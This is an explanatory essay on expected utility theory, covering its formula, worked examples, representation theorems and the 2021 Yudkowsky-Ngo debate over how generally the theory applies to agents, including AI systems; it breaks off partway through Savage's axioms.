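# Is expected utility theory simple enough to apply to any agent without special assumptions?

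## What does expected utility theory say?

Expected utility theory is an account of how an agent should choose when the results of its choices are uncertain. An agent is usually a person, but in principle it can be anything that makes choices. According to the theory, a rational agent evaluates each available act by multiplying how much it wants each possible outcome by how likely the act is to bring it about, then adding up the results. It picks the act with the highest total. On many versions of the theory, the agent does not have to do this arithmetic, as long as it chooses as if it had.

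The idea grew out of gambling. In letters of 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat valued a gamble by the average sum of money it would pay. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced money in that calculation with utility, a measure of how much the money is worth to the person who gets it. Frank Ramsey in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954 gave the theory its modern mathematical form. Economists now use it to explain, for example, the demand for insurance.

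People use expected utility theory for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as an account of how people ought to choose, and acknowledges that it often predicts their actual choices incorrectly. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma also describes an interpretive use, in which an observer assumes that someone's choices fit the theory and infers from them what that person believes and wants. The theory's generality matters most for this use, because the observer needs some reason to think that the agent's choices fit the theory.

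### Outcomes, paths and lotteries

An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences are about. Often it is an end state, such as one where the patient has recovered or the walker has got home dry. But an agent may also care how things came about, for example whether anyone broke a promise along the way. The outcome then has to be one complete way events could unfold over time, including the agent's own actions. This is also called a "history" or "trajectory".

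Descriptions of outcomes grow quickly once an agent cares about more than one thing. Thoma's example is the decision whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. One possible outcome is life on the boat with no storm damage, but anyone making this decision would also care about having enough money for the year. That outcome therefore has to be split into many, one for each bank balance that would make a difference. Thoma cites the philosopher James M. Joyce's rule that a description is incomplete whenever the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Nobody can list outcomes that finely in practice, so people solve a coarser problem and trust that the full one would have the same answer.

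A lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, then a year aboard is a lottery between a year with storm damage and a year without. The probabilities are usually the agent's own degrees of belief, but the mathematics doesn't require this, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances.

### The formula

With these pieces in place, the expected utility of an act is

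EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is the act, o stands for each possible outcome in turn, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and U(o) is its utility, a number expressing how strongly the agent prefers it. The sign Σ means "add these up over all the outcomes". The rule that assigns a number to every outcome is the agent's utility function.

Suppose someone is about to go for a long walk and the probability of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry, and is worth 8 whether or not it rains. Going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

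| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go without | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the walker should take it, even though the day will probably be dry. If p is the probability of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), which equals 8 when p is 0.2. The walker should leave it at home when p is below 0.2.

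Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* justifies multiplying by probabilities by starting from the thought that a sensible rule should consider everything an act might lead to and give likelier outcomes proportionally more weight. The umbrella example shows what goes wrong otherwise. A walker who planned only for the likeliest weather would go without an umbrella at a 49% chance of rain, and one who planned only for the worst would carry one whenever rain was possible at all. There is also a long-run argument, since over hundreds of such walks, going without would almost certainly average close to 7 per walk, while carrying would give 8 every time. That is a good reason to follow the rule in repeated choices, but a much weaker one for a choice that an agent faces once.

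Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret P(o | a). The disagreement doesn't affect the umbrella example, since carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor (let us suppose) gives any evidence of it. It does matter in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right nine times in ten, whichever way people choose, has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Evidential decision theorists read P(o | a) as an ordinary conditional probability. Taking only the closed box is evidence that it contains the $1 million, so the expected payoff is $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theorists count only what the act itself brings about. The choice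 can't change what is in the closed box, so they take both boxes and get $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. Both groups accept expected utility theory but disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating expected utility.

### What the numbers mean

The ranking of the outcomes doesn't settle whether to take the umbrella. If the value of carrying it drops from 8 to 6 and the ranking stays the same, going without becomes the better choice, by 7 to 6. The decision therefore also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the values, and something has to determine those sizes.

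Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are varied until the traveller has no preference. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

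The walker's 8 has the same meaning. On a scale from 0 for getting wet to 10 for staying dry with free hands, it means that the walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst. This is the point at which the choice flips, so the utility of 8 and the threshold of 0.2 express the same fact.

The 0 and the 10, by contrast, are arbitrary. If we double every utility in the example and add 3, carrying the umbrella scores 19 and going without it scores 17, so carrying it still scores higher. Utility is like temperature, which can be measured equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit even though the two scales have different zeros and degree sizes. So no outcome is "twice as good" as another in any absolute sense. However, the ratio between two gaps in utility is the same on every permissible scale. For the walker,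 the gap between getting wet and carrying the umbrella is always four times the gap between carrying it and staying dry with free hands.

Expected utility theory also doesn't let anyone compare two people's utilities without some further assumption. Two travellers might have the same preferences among the three cities, and among all lotteries over them, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option.

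Utility is not the same as money. Bernoulli gave the classic reason, which is that each additional ducat matters less the more of them a person has. Suppose a ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so that it pays 10,000 on average. A rich man may sensibly buy it for 9,000 ducats, but a pauper would be foolish to pay that much.

Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure. Thoma points out that this would make true altruism irrational, since a rational agent could never give up any of its own expected pleasure to help someone else. Most decision theorists today take utility to measure preference, whatever the preference is for. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, counts everything that moves the agent, including bodily cravings, moral commitments and terror, so a soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades may be maximising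 expected utility. An agent's desires can be faulty even when it maximises expected utility. For example, someone whose partner has manipulated them into wanting to please no matter what may act just as the formula recommends.

Expected utility theory is also different from utilitarianism, the moral doctrine that everyone's welfare counts equally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, apologises for the confusing name in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His 2021 exchange with the researcher Richard Ngo centred on how general the theory is.

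### Summaries of choice or causes of it

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given, while Savage's derives both probabilities and utilities from the preferences alone.

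These theorems start with preferences and derive numbers from them, without settling what the numbers represent. On the as-if reading, the numbers summarize the agent's choices and need not correspond to anything inside it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. His spending fits a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well. Either price describes his spending accurately even if he has never thought of a figure, considers it taboo to price a life, and simply shuffles the budget until he can see no way to save anyone else.

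On the realist reading, utilities are actual strengths of desire and probabilities are actual degrees of belief, and together they cause the choice. The walker picks up the umbrella because they dislike getting wet and suspect that it will rain. A representation theorem cannot establish this by itself. It shows that someone could describe the agent as maximising expected utility, but other descriptions may fit the same choices. For example, a walker who takes an umbrella out of habit whenever the forecast chance of rain reaches 20% could take one on the same days as a walker who weighs the matter afresh each morning.

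The as-if reading is only partly easier to apply to any agent, because it assumes nothing about what goes on inside the agent but a great deal about the order in its preferences. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood points out that on this reading, which he calls "formalist" or "operational", having a utility function just is having preferences that obey the axioms, so an agent who breaks even one of them has no utility function. The realist reading tends to assume more about the agent's mind and less about the order in its preferences. If strength of desire is a real feature of a mind, it may still be measurable where the agent has never compared some of the options and no theorem applies.

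### Coherence and consequentialism

Arguments about the theory's scope often confuse two properties of agents, coherence and consequentialism. Coherence is how well an agent's preferences and probabilities fit together, as defined by the axioms. Consequentialism, in this debate, means choosing actions for their predicted outcomes. (In moral philosophy, the same word names a theory of right and wrong.) Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of people going to the airport because they want to be in Oxford later, not because they like airports. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is also a consequentialist, but only within the game.

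Some systems get similar results without predicting anything. Natural selection led spiders to spin webs because catching prey helped earlier spiders reproduce, and this required no model of the future. Arbital calls such processes pseudoconsequentialist. They differ from planning when circumstances change. A planner aiming at reproduction would have adjusted to human birth control at once, but natural selection did not.

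John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the 2021 exchange, held that coherence and consequentialism can each occur without the other. For coherence alone, he gave the example of a conservative vector field in physics, such as gravity. Each point in the field has a single number, its potential, and the force always pushes from higher potential to lower, so following it never leads in a circle. A coherent agent's preferences have the same structure, though a falling stone does no forecasting. Conversely, an agent with ample resources can plan its way to a goal without being at all coherent. A rich traveller might correctly work out how to reach Oxford but, along the way, sell a train ticket at a loss and buy it back at full price.

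Wentworth did expect coherence and consequentialism to go together much of the time, since choosing by predicted results tends to produce roughly coherent preferences. But while coherence has an exact definition, Wentworth knew of no good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky means by consequentialism, and so found it hard to check that two people using the word meant the same thing.

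## Why might the theory need no special assumptions?

In a typed conversation with Ngo on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that expected utility theory needs no exotic assumptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, had set up the chat channels. In their first conversation there, on 5 September, the two had disagreed about whether an AI could become very good at understanding the world without also becoming good at pursuing goals in it. Ngo thought this plausible. Yudkowsky thought the two abilities had too much in common, and compared the idea to a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. On 14 September, Ngo wanted to know what Yudkowsky meant by a utility function.

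### Exploitation and honour

Ngo asked what a human's utility function assigns numbers to. Yudkowsky suggested exercises instead of naming a kind of thing. In each exercise, the student takes an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility theory and works out how to pump money out of it or offer it money that it would pass up. Yudkowsky thought that doing this a few dozen times would convey the concept.

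He also gave a general reason to expect the exercises to succeed. An agent has limited resources to prepare for the different ways the future might go. Unless it gives each possible future a numerical weight and divides its resources according to those weights, someone can take its money. In his view, this is why thinking beings regard some things as more likely than others.

Suppose a farmer can protect her crop against frost or drought. On Monday she swaps three units of frost protection for one unit of drought protection. On Tuesday, having learned nothing new, she swaps the unit of drought protection for one unit of frost protection. She has lost two units of frost protection and gained nothing. If she had settled how likely frost and drought were, and how much damage each would do, she would have refused at least one of the trades. The example shows how an agent without consistent weights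 can lose this way, but not that every such agent will meet somebody who offers it such trades.

Ngo then brought up an agent with some high-level concept, such as honour, that leads it to turn down offers of money. Yudkowsky replied that there were two possibilities:

- Honour is something that an observer can see as helping the agent along a path through time to some destination.
- Honour is not something that would come into existence through optimisation for other final outcomes.

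A merchant might refuse a bribe. If her reputation for honesty then wins her contracts for years, the refusal looks like a loss only to an observer who ignores those later contracts. If honour brings her nothing beyond itself, a process that selects for something else, such as surviving offspring, would not have produced her sense of honour.

That last point is about where agents come from, and it leaves open whether an honourable agent can be coherent. A merchant who prefers being poor and honest to being rich and corrupt may satisfy every axiom. Yudkowsky claims that optimisation for other things would not create her. But honour may have helped people's ancestors to survive, and their descendants may still value it for its own sake, even where it only harms them. His two possibilities don't obviously cover this case.

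Ngo then raised a related objection, that people often don't see their concepts as a means to an end. His example was the instinct that killing is simply wrong, whatever the results. Yet evolution produced those concepts. Yudkowsky answered that people still have a consequentialist structure but have poor insight into it. When someone counts sheep, 2 + 2 = 4 is the right answer whether or not they think about why. Ngo had taken Yudkowsky to mean that the agent itself must see what its honour is for. Yudkowsky had meant an outside observer, and said he would never have credited anything short of a superintelligence with so much understanding of itself.

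This makes the theory far more widely applicable, because an agent no longer has to think explicitly about consequences. But it also relies heavily on the observer's interpretation. An ingenious observer could probably invent a goal for almost any habit, so there has to be some way to identify invented goals.

### From the savanna to the Moon

Ngo doubted that a structure which evolved in one environment would work in another. He argued that if people still act as consequentialists in modern surroundings, it must be because they can reflect on what they are doing or because those surroundings strongly resemble the old ones. Yudkowsky disagreed. He said the behaviour carried over because the coherence underlying it was simple, and a very simple pattern can generalise across weak similarities. In his view, the idea that explains why the human brain works is much simpler than the brain itself.

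Yudkowsky thinks that wanting, predicting and combining the two are like addition, in that they carry over to new cases. Someone who has learned to add apples can add ships without further lessons, whereas someone who has memorised which berries are safe in one valley may be helpless in the next. Yudkowsky did not think particular moral instincts were like addition. When Ngo asked whether the instinct not to kill was one of these simple patterns, he said no, and doubted that it was even universal. He recalled a figure of 40% for the share of deaths among Yanomami men, in the Amazon, that happen in fights within the tribe.

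Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for the savanna, but people used those same brains to get to the Moon. None of our ancestors had more children because they could plot a lunar orbit, so whatever evolution put into the brain was more general than a collection of tricks for life on the savanna.

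The Moon landing is good evidence that humans can plan towards distant goals in settings quite unlike the ones they evolved in, which is what consequentialism means in this debate. It is much weaker evidence that humans are coherent. A space programme with a large enough budget can reach the Moon while wasting money in ways that no coherent agent would, much as Wentworth's well-resourced planner can reach a goal despite incoherent preferences. Apollo was also the work of many people who wanted different things, so it is not obvious whose utility function we should infer from the landing.

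### The dispute over prediction

Ngo said that he was asking for successful predictions that somebody had made using utility as an abstraction, a narrower request than evidence for the abstraction itself. Yudkowsky replied that there were few, because people had already made all of the theory's deep predictions for shallower reasons. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic answers that everyone knew that already. Yudkowsky's imaginary evolutionary psychologist replies that no other theory of the human mind predicts it, and that organisms could just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

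Ngo accepted that most of a theory's implications will be familiar. But the theory of evolution has also led to various new predictions, and he expected the same of expected utility theory if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky offered a forecast about how trained AI systems would choose, which nobody could yet check. When Ngo again asked for successes, Yudkowsky predicted that people will want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and prefer actions they think are likely to lead to what they strongly want. He said his fears about AI rested on nothing more exotic than that.

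Ngo objected that any theory can match what we already know. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that a theory matches it only if the theory's implications are validly derived, and that valid derivations from different theories don't fit the past equally well. Ngo replied that they were arguing about precisely whether Yudkowsky had derived his conclusions validly.

One of Yudkowsky's examples makes a more testable prediction. If somebody wants money and a new regulation blocks their way of making it, the theory predicts that they will look for a way around the regulation. A creature of pure habit would keep trying the old method or give up, so the example supports the claim that people pursue goals. But someone who looks for a loophole may still have circular preferences, or may weigh probabilities quite differently than the formula requires, so the example barely tests the mathematical part of the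 theory.

Ngo's deeper worry was that people who find a theory that fits the known data beautifully tend to overestimate how much the data support it. Falsifiable predictions seemed to him about the only reliable protection against this, and he was surprised that the lack of them didn't trouble Yudkowsky more. Yudkowsky asked in return how anyone was supposed to prove such a simple theory. If people want things, expect things, and choose by combining the strengths of those wants and expectations, he asked, what would they do that no other theory could predict?

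Yudkowsky then asked whether numbers, addition and probability were "deep fundamental theories" too. Ngo said they were, and that all of them had led to successful new predictions. For probability, he cited most applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the total of many small independent influences follows a bell curve even when the individual influences don't. Yudkowsky said that by that standard he could credit expected utility theory with every algorithm that uses it, including methods for deciding when to stop searching and accept what is on offer. He thought this would be too easy a way to score points, and an invalid one. Ngo thought the algorithms were better than nothing but reflected shallower properties of the theory.

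I think it is right to discount algorithms that maximise expected utility as evidence. When they make good decisions, they show that the formula is useful to designers, but not whether a person, or anything else that nobody designed to use the formula, chooses in the same way.

Yudkowsky said that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation available, and that people who refuse to reason from them end up relying on other theories without admitting it. He did not claim to be certain, and compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has to guess which way is north and should be less confident in the guess than in a detailed map. Soares suspected that the disagreement was really about what kinds of observations justify what kinds of conclusions.

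### Is it the kind of theory that predicts?

The argument continued in the comments under the transcript, where Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was treating probability theory as the same kind of theory as Newtonian gravity. Newton's theory is a claim about how the world happens to work, and people came to trust it because of its bold predictions, such as the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is a body of valid reasoning, so nobody should expect it to make predictions of that kind. Yudkowsky thought the proper question about such an abstraction was how we know that some particular thing in the world is close to it. For example, it makes sense to ask Newton how he knows that his calculus describes the planets, but not to ask him to prove that calculus is powerful by producing a valuable object with it, as if it were alchemy.

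If a die is fair and its rolls are independent, the chance of two sixes in a row is 1/36. A die that keeps landing on six shows that it isn't fair, without refuting probability theory. Similarly, an animal whose preferences go in circles would refute the claim that it maximises expected utility, but not the mathematics of expected utility. If the theory is read as mathematics in this way, it needs no assumptions about the world, but every use of it assumes that the agent is close enough to the abstraction.

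Ngo replied that they first had to settle whether the abstraction made sense at all. When Yudkowsky called something a prediction of consequentialism, Ngo couldn't tell whether the idea was definite enough to predict anything. He would have had much the same trouble if the investor George Soros had called it a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's theory of how beliefs and markets affect each other. Ngo would ideally have had a full explanation from Yudkowsky, but since that had proved difficult, he considered impressive advance predictions a second-best way to distinguish a precise abstraction from an evocative metaphor. He accepted that expected utility theory is well defined in very limited artificial settings, but compared some wider uses, with deliberate exaggeration, to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows.

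Ngo's objection is weak against the formula itself, which is as exact as probability theory once someone has supplied the outcomes, utilities and probabilities. It is stronger against consequentialism, which Wentworth also could not formulate mathematically, and against the step of deriving the formula's inputs from a real agent. People agree on what counts as a six before a die is thrown, but when a merchant refuses a bribe, an observer still has to decide whether the outcome is "poorer" or "poorer but honest". That choice affects whether she seems to act against her own preferences.

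### The comparison with thermodynamics

Some commenters compared expected utility theory to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. One of them, Vaniver, cited the rule that no engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, an idealised engine that physicists use as a benchmark. Another reader pointed out that the rule applies only to heat engines. The limit is 1 − C/H, where H and C are the absolute temperatures of the engine's hot and cold sides, so an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 40% of its heat into work. If an engine seemed to beat the limit, Vaniver would suspect an unseen source of energy before doubting thermodynamics. Vaniver would reconsider if there were enough such engines, or a better theory that explained both these engines and the old observations.

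A commenter called dxu went further, arguing that some theories follow so directly from more basic facts that people who understand them cannot imagine a coherent world, otherwise like ours, in which those theories are false. For example, Noether's theorem derives the conservation of energy from the fact that the laws of physics stay the same over time. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find a flaw in the derivation or show that the laws do change over time. Dxu gave little weight to general warnings about bias and missing predictions because they do neither.

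The analogy does show that it can be reasonable to keep a theory despite an apparent counterexample. If a person seems to be wasting money, it makes sense to check whether they are getting something the observer has missed, and Wentworth proposed the same approach to apparent waste in a bacterium. The analogy also shows that a theory can rule things out without describing any mechanism, as when an engineer rejects a perpetual motion machine without looking at the gears.

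But the analogy can't give expected utility theory the same authority. We can measure the temperatures of the engine's hot and cold sides without knowing how well it performs, so the 40% limit is fixed before the test. Observers usually infer what people want and expect from the same choices they are trying to explain. Without an independent measure, they can make any choice fit the theory by adding a hidden desire.

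The derivations also have different premises. Noether's theorem assumes a symmetry that physicists have tested extensively, while a representation theorem assumes axioms about an agent's preferences, and whether a given agent satisfies them is the point in dispute. In reply to dxu, Ngo added that people should not accept that somebody has a deep theory until they have seen some compelling parts of it, because otherwise they would also have to accept deep theories linking advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and much else. Yudkowsky himself had acknowledged a difference during the original conversation. He said that if they were discussing thermodynamics, he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate.

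### Decision theory as common sense

The idea that expected utility theory only spells out what everyone already believes is much older than the 2021 exchange. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, including how he moves and what light and sound reach him, but at first knows nothing about his mind. Lewis asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

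Lewis answered that the solution has to fit the principles of our ordinary theory of persons, and he listed six. One, the Rationalization Principle, requires the interpreter to give Karl beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, his assigned beliefs and desires should make raising it a good thing to do. Lewis hoped to state this exactly using decision theory. The interpreter lists the mutually exclusive ways Karl could behave at that moment, and the one that actually happens should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it, given those beliefs and desires.

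Lewis insisted that the principles defining belief and desire come from common sense, not specialist science, because everybody shares these concepts. He saw that decision theory might seem to violate this requirement, but replied that, "if we omit the frills", it is a systematic account of what follows from well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice. On this view, the theory needs no special assumptions because anyone who talks about what people want and believe is already committed to it.

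Lewis also separated two parts of the ordinary theory that people later conflated when arguing over prediction. One is a definition: something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the principles. The other is the empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a system. Lewis thought this claim so well confirmed that we take it for granted. Yudkowsky's remark that people want things and expect things is the same sort of claim, and is hard to deny. However, Lewis's platitudes are about people, so their familiarity gives much less support to the idea that the theory also fits animals, organisations or machines.

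Lewis did not think decision theory alone could identify Karl's beliefs and desires, either. He also relied on a Principle of Charity, under which the interpreter gives Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that the interpreter would have had with Karl's evidence and training. The principle allows for differences in upbringing, such as whether Karl learned to like raw eel. Lewis's definition also requires only rough conformity, whereas a representation theorem requires preferences that satisfy its axioms exactly.

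Philip Pettit (1991), in *Decision theory and folk psychology*, objected that decision theory leaves out an important part of ordinary psychology: people want particular options because of the properties they think those options have. The formula takes the utility of each complete outcome as given. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, develops a related objection to Lewis's passage. In an ordinary explanation, someone drinks from a mug because they want coffee and believe there is coffee in it. A preference in decision theory is about something much more specific, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late, with enough left for one's flatmate.

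As with the year on the boat, the description has to include whatever the agent cares about. Otherwise someone who usually chooses coffee, but takes tea when the flatmate would go without, looks inconsistent. But Thoma doubts that people have a separate mental state for every combination of things they care about, even when they are choosing deliberately and for good reasons. The theory needs these separate states, and the platitude, which was about wanting coffee, doesn't provide them.

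Thoma's solution is to treat the preferences in decision theory as descriptions of choices, which observers can then use to work out the broader desires behind them. This version of the as-if reading keeps the theory very general. It can cover choices made from habit, impulse or careful deliberation, and researchers have applied it fruitfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates. However, the theory then describes agents' choices as consistent rather than directly describing what they want, and that is less obviously a platitude.

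### Three senses of "simple"

Calling expected utility theory simple could mean that it is easy to state, makes few assumptions, or is easy to apply. A theory can have any one of these virtues without the others.

Expected utility theory is simple to state, either as a one-line formula or as Yudkowsky's remark that people want things, predict things and combine the strengths to choose. But these two statements are not equivalent. Suppose the walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella faces a 15% chance of rain. Going without has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, which is more than the 8 for carrying it. A more cautious walker might square the probability of each outcome before multiplying. Carrying the umbrella still scores 8, because staying dry that way is certain, but going without scores only 0.85² × 10, or about 7.2, so this walker takes the umbrella. Both walkers want things,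 predict things and combine the strengths to choose, but only the first is maximising expected utility with these numbers.

So the everyday version assumes little, but the formula also requires a single number for every outcome and an agent that combines those numbers with probabilities in one particular way. A short claim can still assume a lot. "Everyone earns the same" is much shorter than a table of incomes because it assumes that all the incomes are equal. In his forecast about AI systems, Yudkowsky expected them to multiply the weights only "by default, usually, roughly". The Moon landing and the search for loopholes support the everyday version, but they would look much the same if people combined wants and expectations in some other sensible way.

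A theory that needs few assumptions can still be hard to apply. It takes almost no assumptions to show that a delivery van with a hundred stops has a shortest route, but finding that route can be very hard. Yudkowsky said that he could often look at something for a few seconds and see how to interpret it as navigating paths through time, but that other people couldn't, and he didn't know which exercises would teach them. Lewis gave his imaginary interpreter every physical fact about Karl and asked what those facts determine. He did not offer the platitudes as a method for finding it out.

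## What do the mathematical theorems assume?

The claim that people choose by combining the strengths of their desires and predictions doesn't specify how they combine them. Representation theorems specify this by adding axioms about preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the simplest of the famous ones, because it derives only the utilities. Savage's theorem and the one by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker also derive the probabilities, but they make bigger assumptions about what the agent has preferences over.

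### The four axioms

L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M means that it is indifferent. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem and an example of mixing that also works for the traveller's three cities. Suppose L gives Cardiff a probability of 0.7 and Bangkok 0.3, while N gives Cardiff 0.2, Bangkok 0.3 and Amsterdam 0.5. If p is 0.6, the mixture gives Cardiff a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, Bangkok 0.3 and Amsterdam 0.2.

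The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare every pair of lotteries, and a tie counts as a comparison.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M.
- Independence: for any N, and any p above 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, point out that the many people who think they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

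Independence is plausible for lotteries but not for mixtures in general. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's preferences obey it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. Someone might prefer a spoonful of sugar to a spoonful of milk but prefer milk to sugar in coffee, because the ingredients end up in the same cup. The prizes in a lottery are never combined like this. If the draw yields L, the agent doesn't get N, so it seems that N should not affect how L compares with M.

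The words "exactly when" matter. A traveller might care only about being certain of Cardiff and be indifferent among all other lotteries. This traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, but is indifferent between an even chance of the two and Amsterdam for certain. Mixing never reverses the traveller's preferences, but it can turn a strict preference into a tie, which cannot happen with an expected utility maximiser. Li's version of the axiom rules this out by covering strict preferences and ties separately.

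### From axioms to numbers

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. By completeness and transitivity, the agent can rank them from worst to best. Call the best b and the worst w. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, every outcome gets the same utility and the proof is finished, so suppose b ≻ w.

Now take any outcome x. Since x is somewhere between w and b, continuity guarantees a probability at which the agent is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives b with that probability and w otherwise. The proof uses this probability as the utility of x:

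x ∼ u(x)b + (1 − u(x))w

This makes u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. The traveller was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so u(Bangkok) = 0.75.

Independence ensures that there is only one such probability. Suppose one lottery gives a 0.8 chance of b, another gives a 0.7 chance, and both otherwise give w. They share a 0.7 chance of b and a 0.2 chance of w, and differ only in the remaining 0.1, where the first gives b and the second gives w. Since b ≻ w, independence makes the first lottery better. More generally, a higher chance of b is always better, so x can't be equivalent to two lotteries with different chances of b.

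The last step is to score whole lotteries. Suppose the traveller faces a 0.2 chance of Cardiff, a 0.4 chance of Bangkok and a 0.4 chance of Amsterdam. By independence, we can replace Bangkok with the equivalent lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam without making the traveller's prospects better or worse. The total chance of Cardiff is then 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5. Doing the same for every outcome in a lottery L turns it into a lottery between b and w in which the chance of b is

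Σ L(x) × u(x)

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to x. This is the expected utility of L. By transitivity, the agent ranks any two lotteries in the same order as their equivalents between b and w, so it prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

The formula multiplies probabilities by utilities because, in the proof, a utility is itself the probability of winning b in a second draw. The chance of getting a given outcome in the first draw and then b in the second is the product of the two probabilities.

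The replacement step also assumes that the agent treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances. Someone who prefers the two-stage lottery for the suspense of a second draw would violate this assumption, which is not among the four axioms. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists it as a fifth axiom, called Reduction. Li builds it into the definition of a lottery, where a mixture is just a list of final probabilities.

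Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility over lotteries satisfies all four axioms. The proof doesn't depend on what the outcomes are. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that outcomes could be whole trajectories instead of end states.

### Deriving probabilities too

In most real choices, nobody tells the agent the probabilities. Savage therefore starts with states, which are ways the world might be that the agent can't control, such as rain or no rain. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, leaving the umbrella at home assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to no rain. An event is a set of states.

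Savage infers an agent's beliefs from its bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage therefore defines one event as more likely than another, for an agent, if the agent would rather have a good outcome depend on the first event than on the second. He gives six axioms for preferences among acts.

| Axiom | What it requires |
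|---|---|
| P1, ordering | Preferences among acts are complete and transitive. |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcome in some event, changing that shared outcome does not change how they compare. |
| P3, state neutrality | Learning which state is actual does not change the ranking of outcomes. |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent prefers to bet on does not depend on the prize. |
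| P5 | The agent strictly prefers at least one act to another. |
| P6, non-atomicity | For any strict preference and any outcome, the states divide into events so small that putting that outcome into any one of them leaves the preference intact. |

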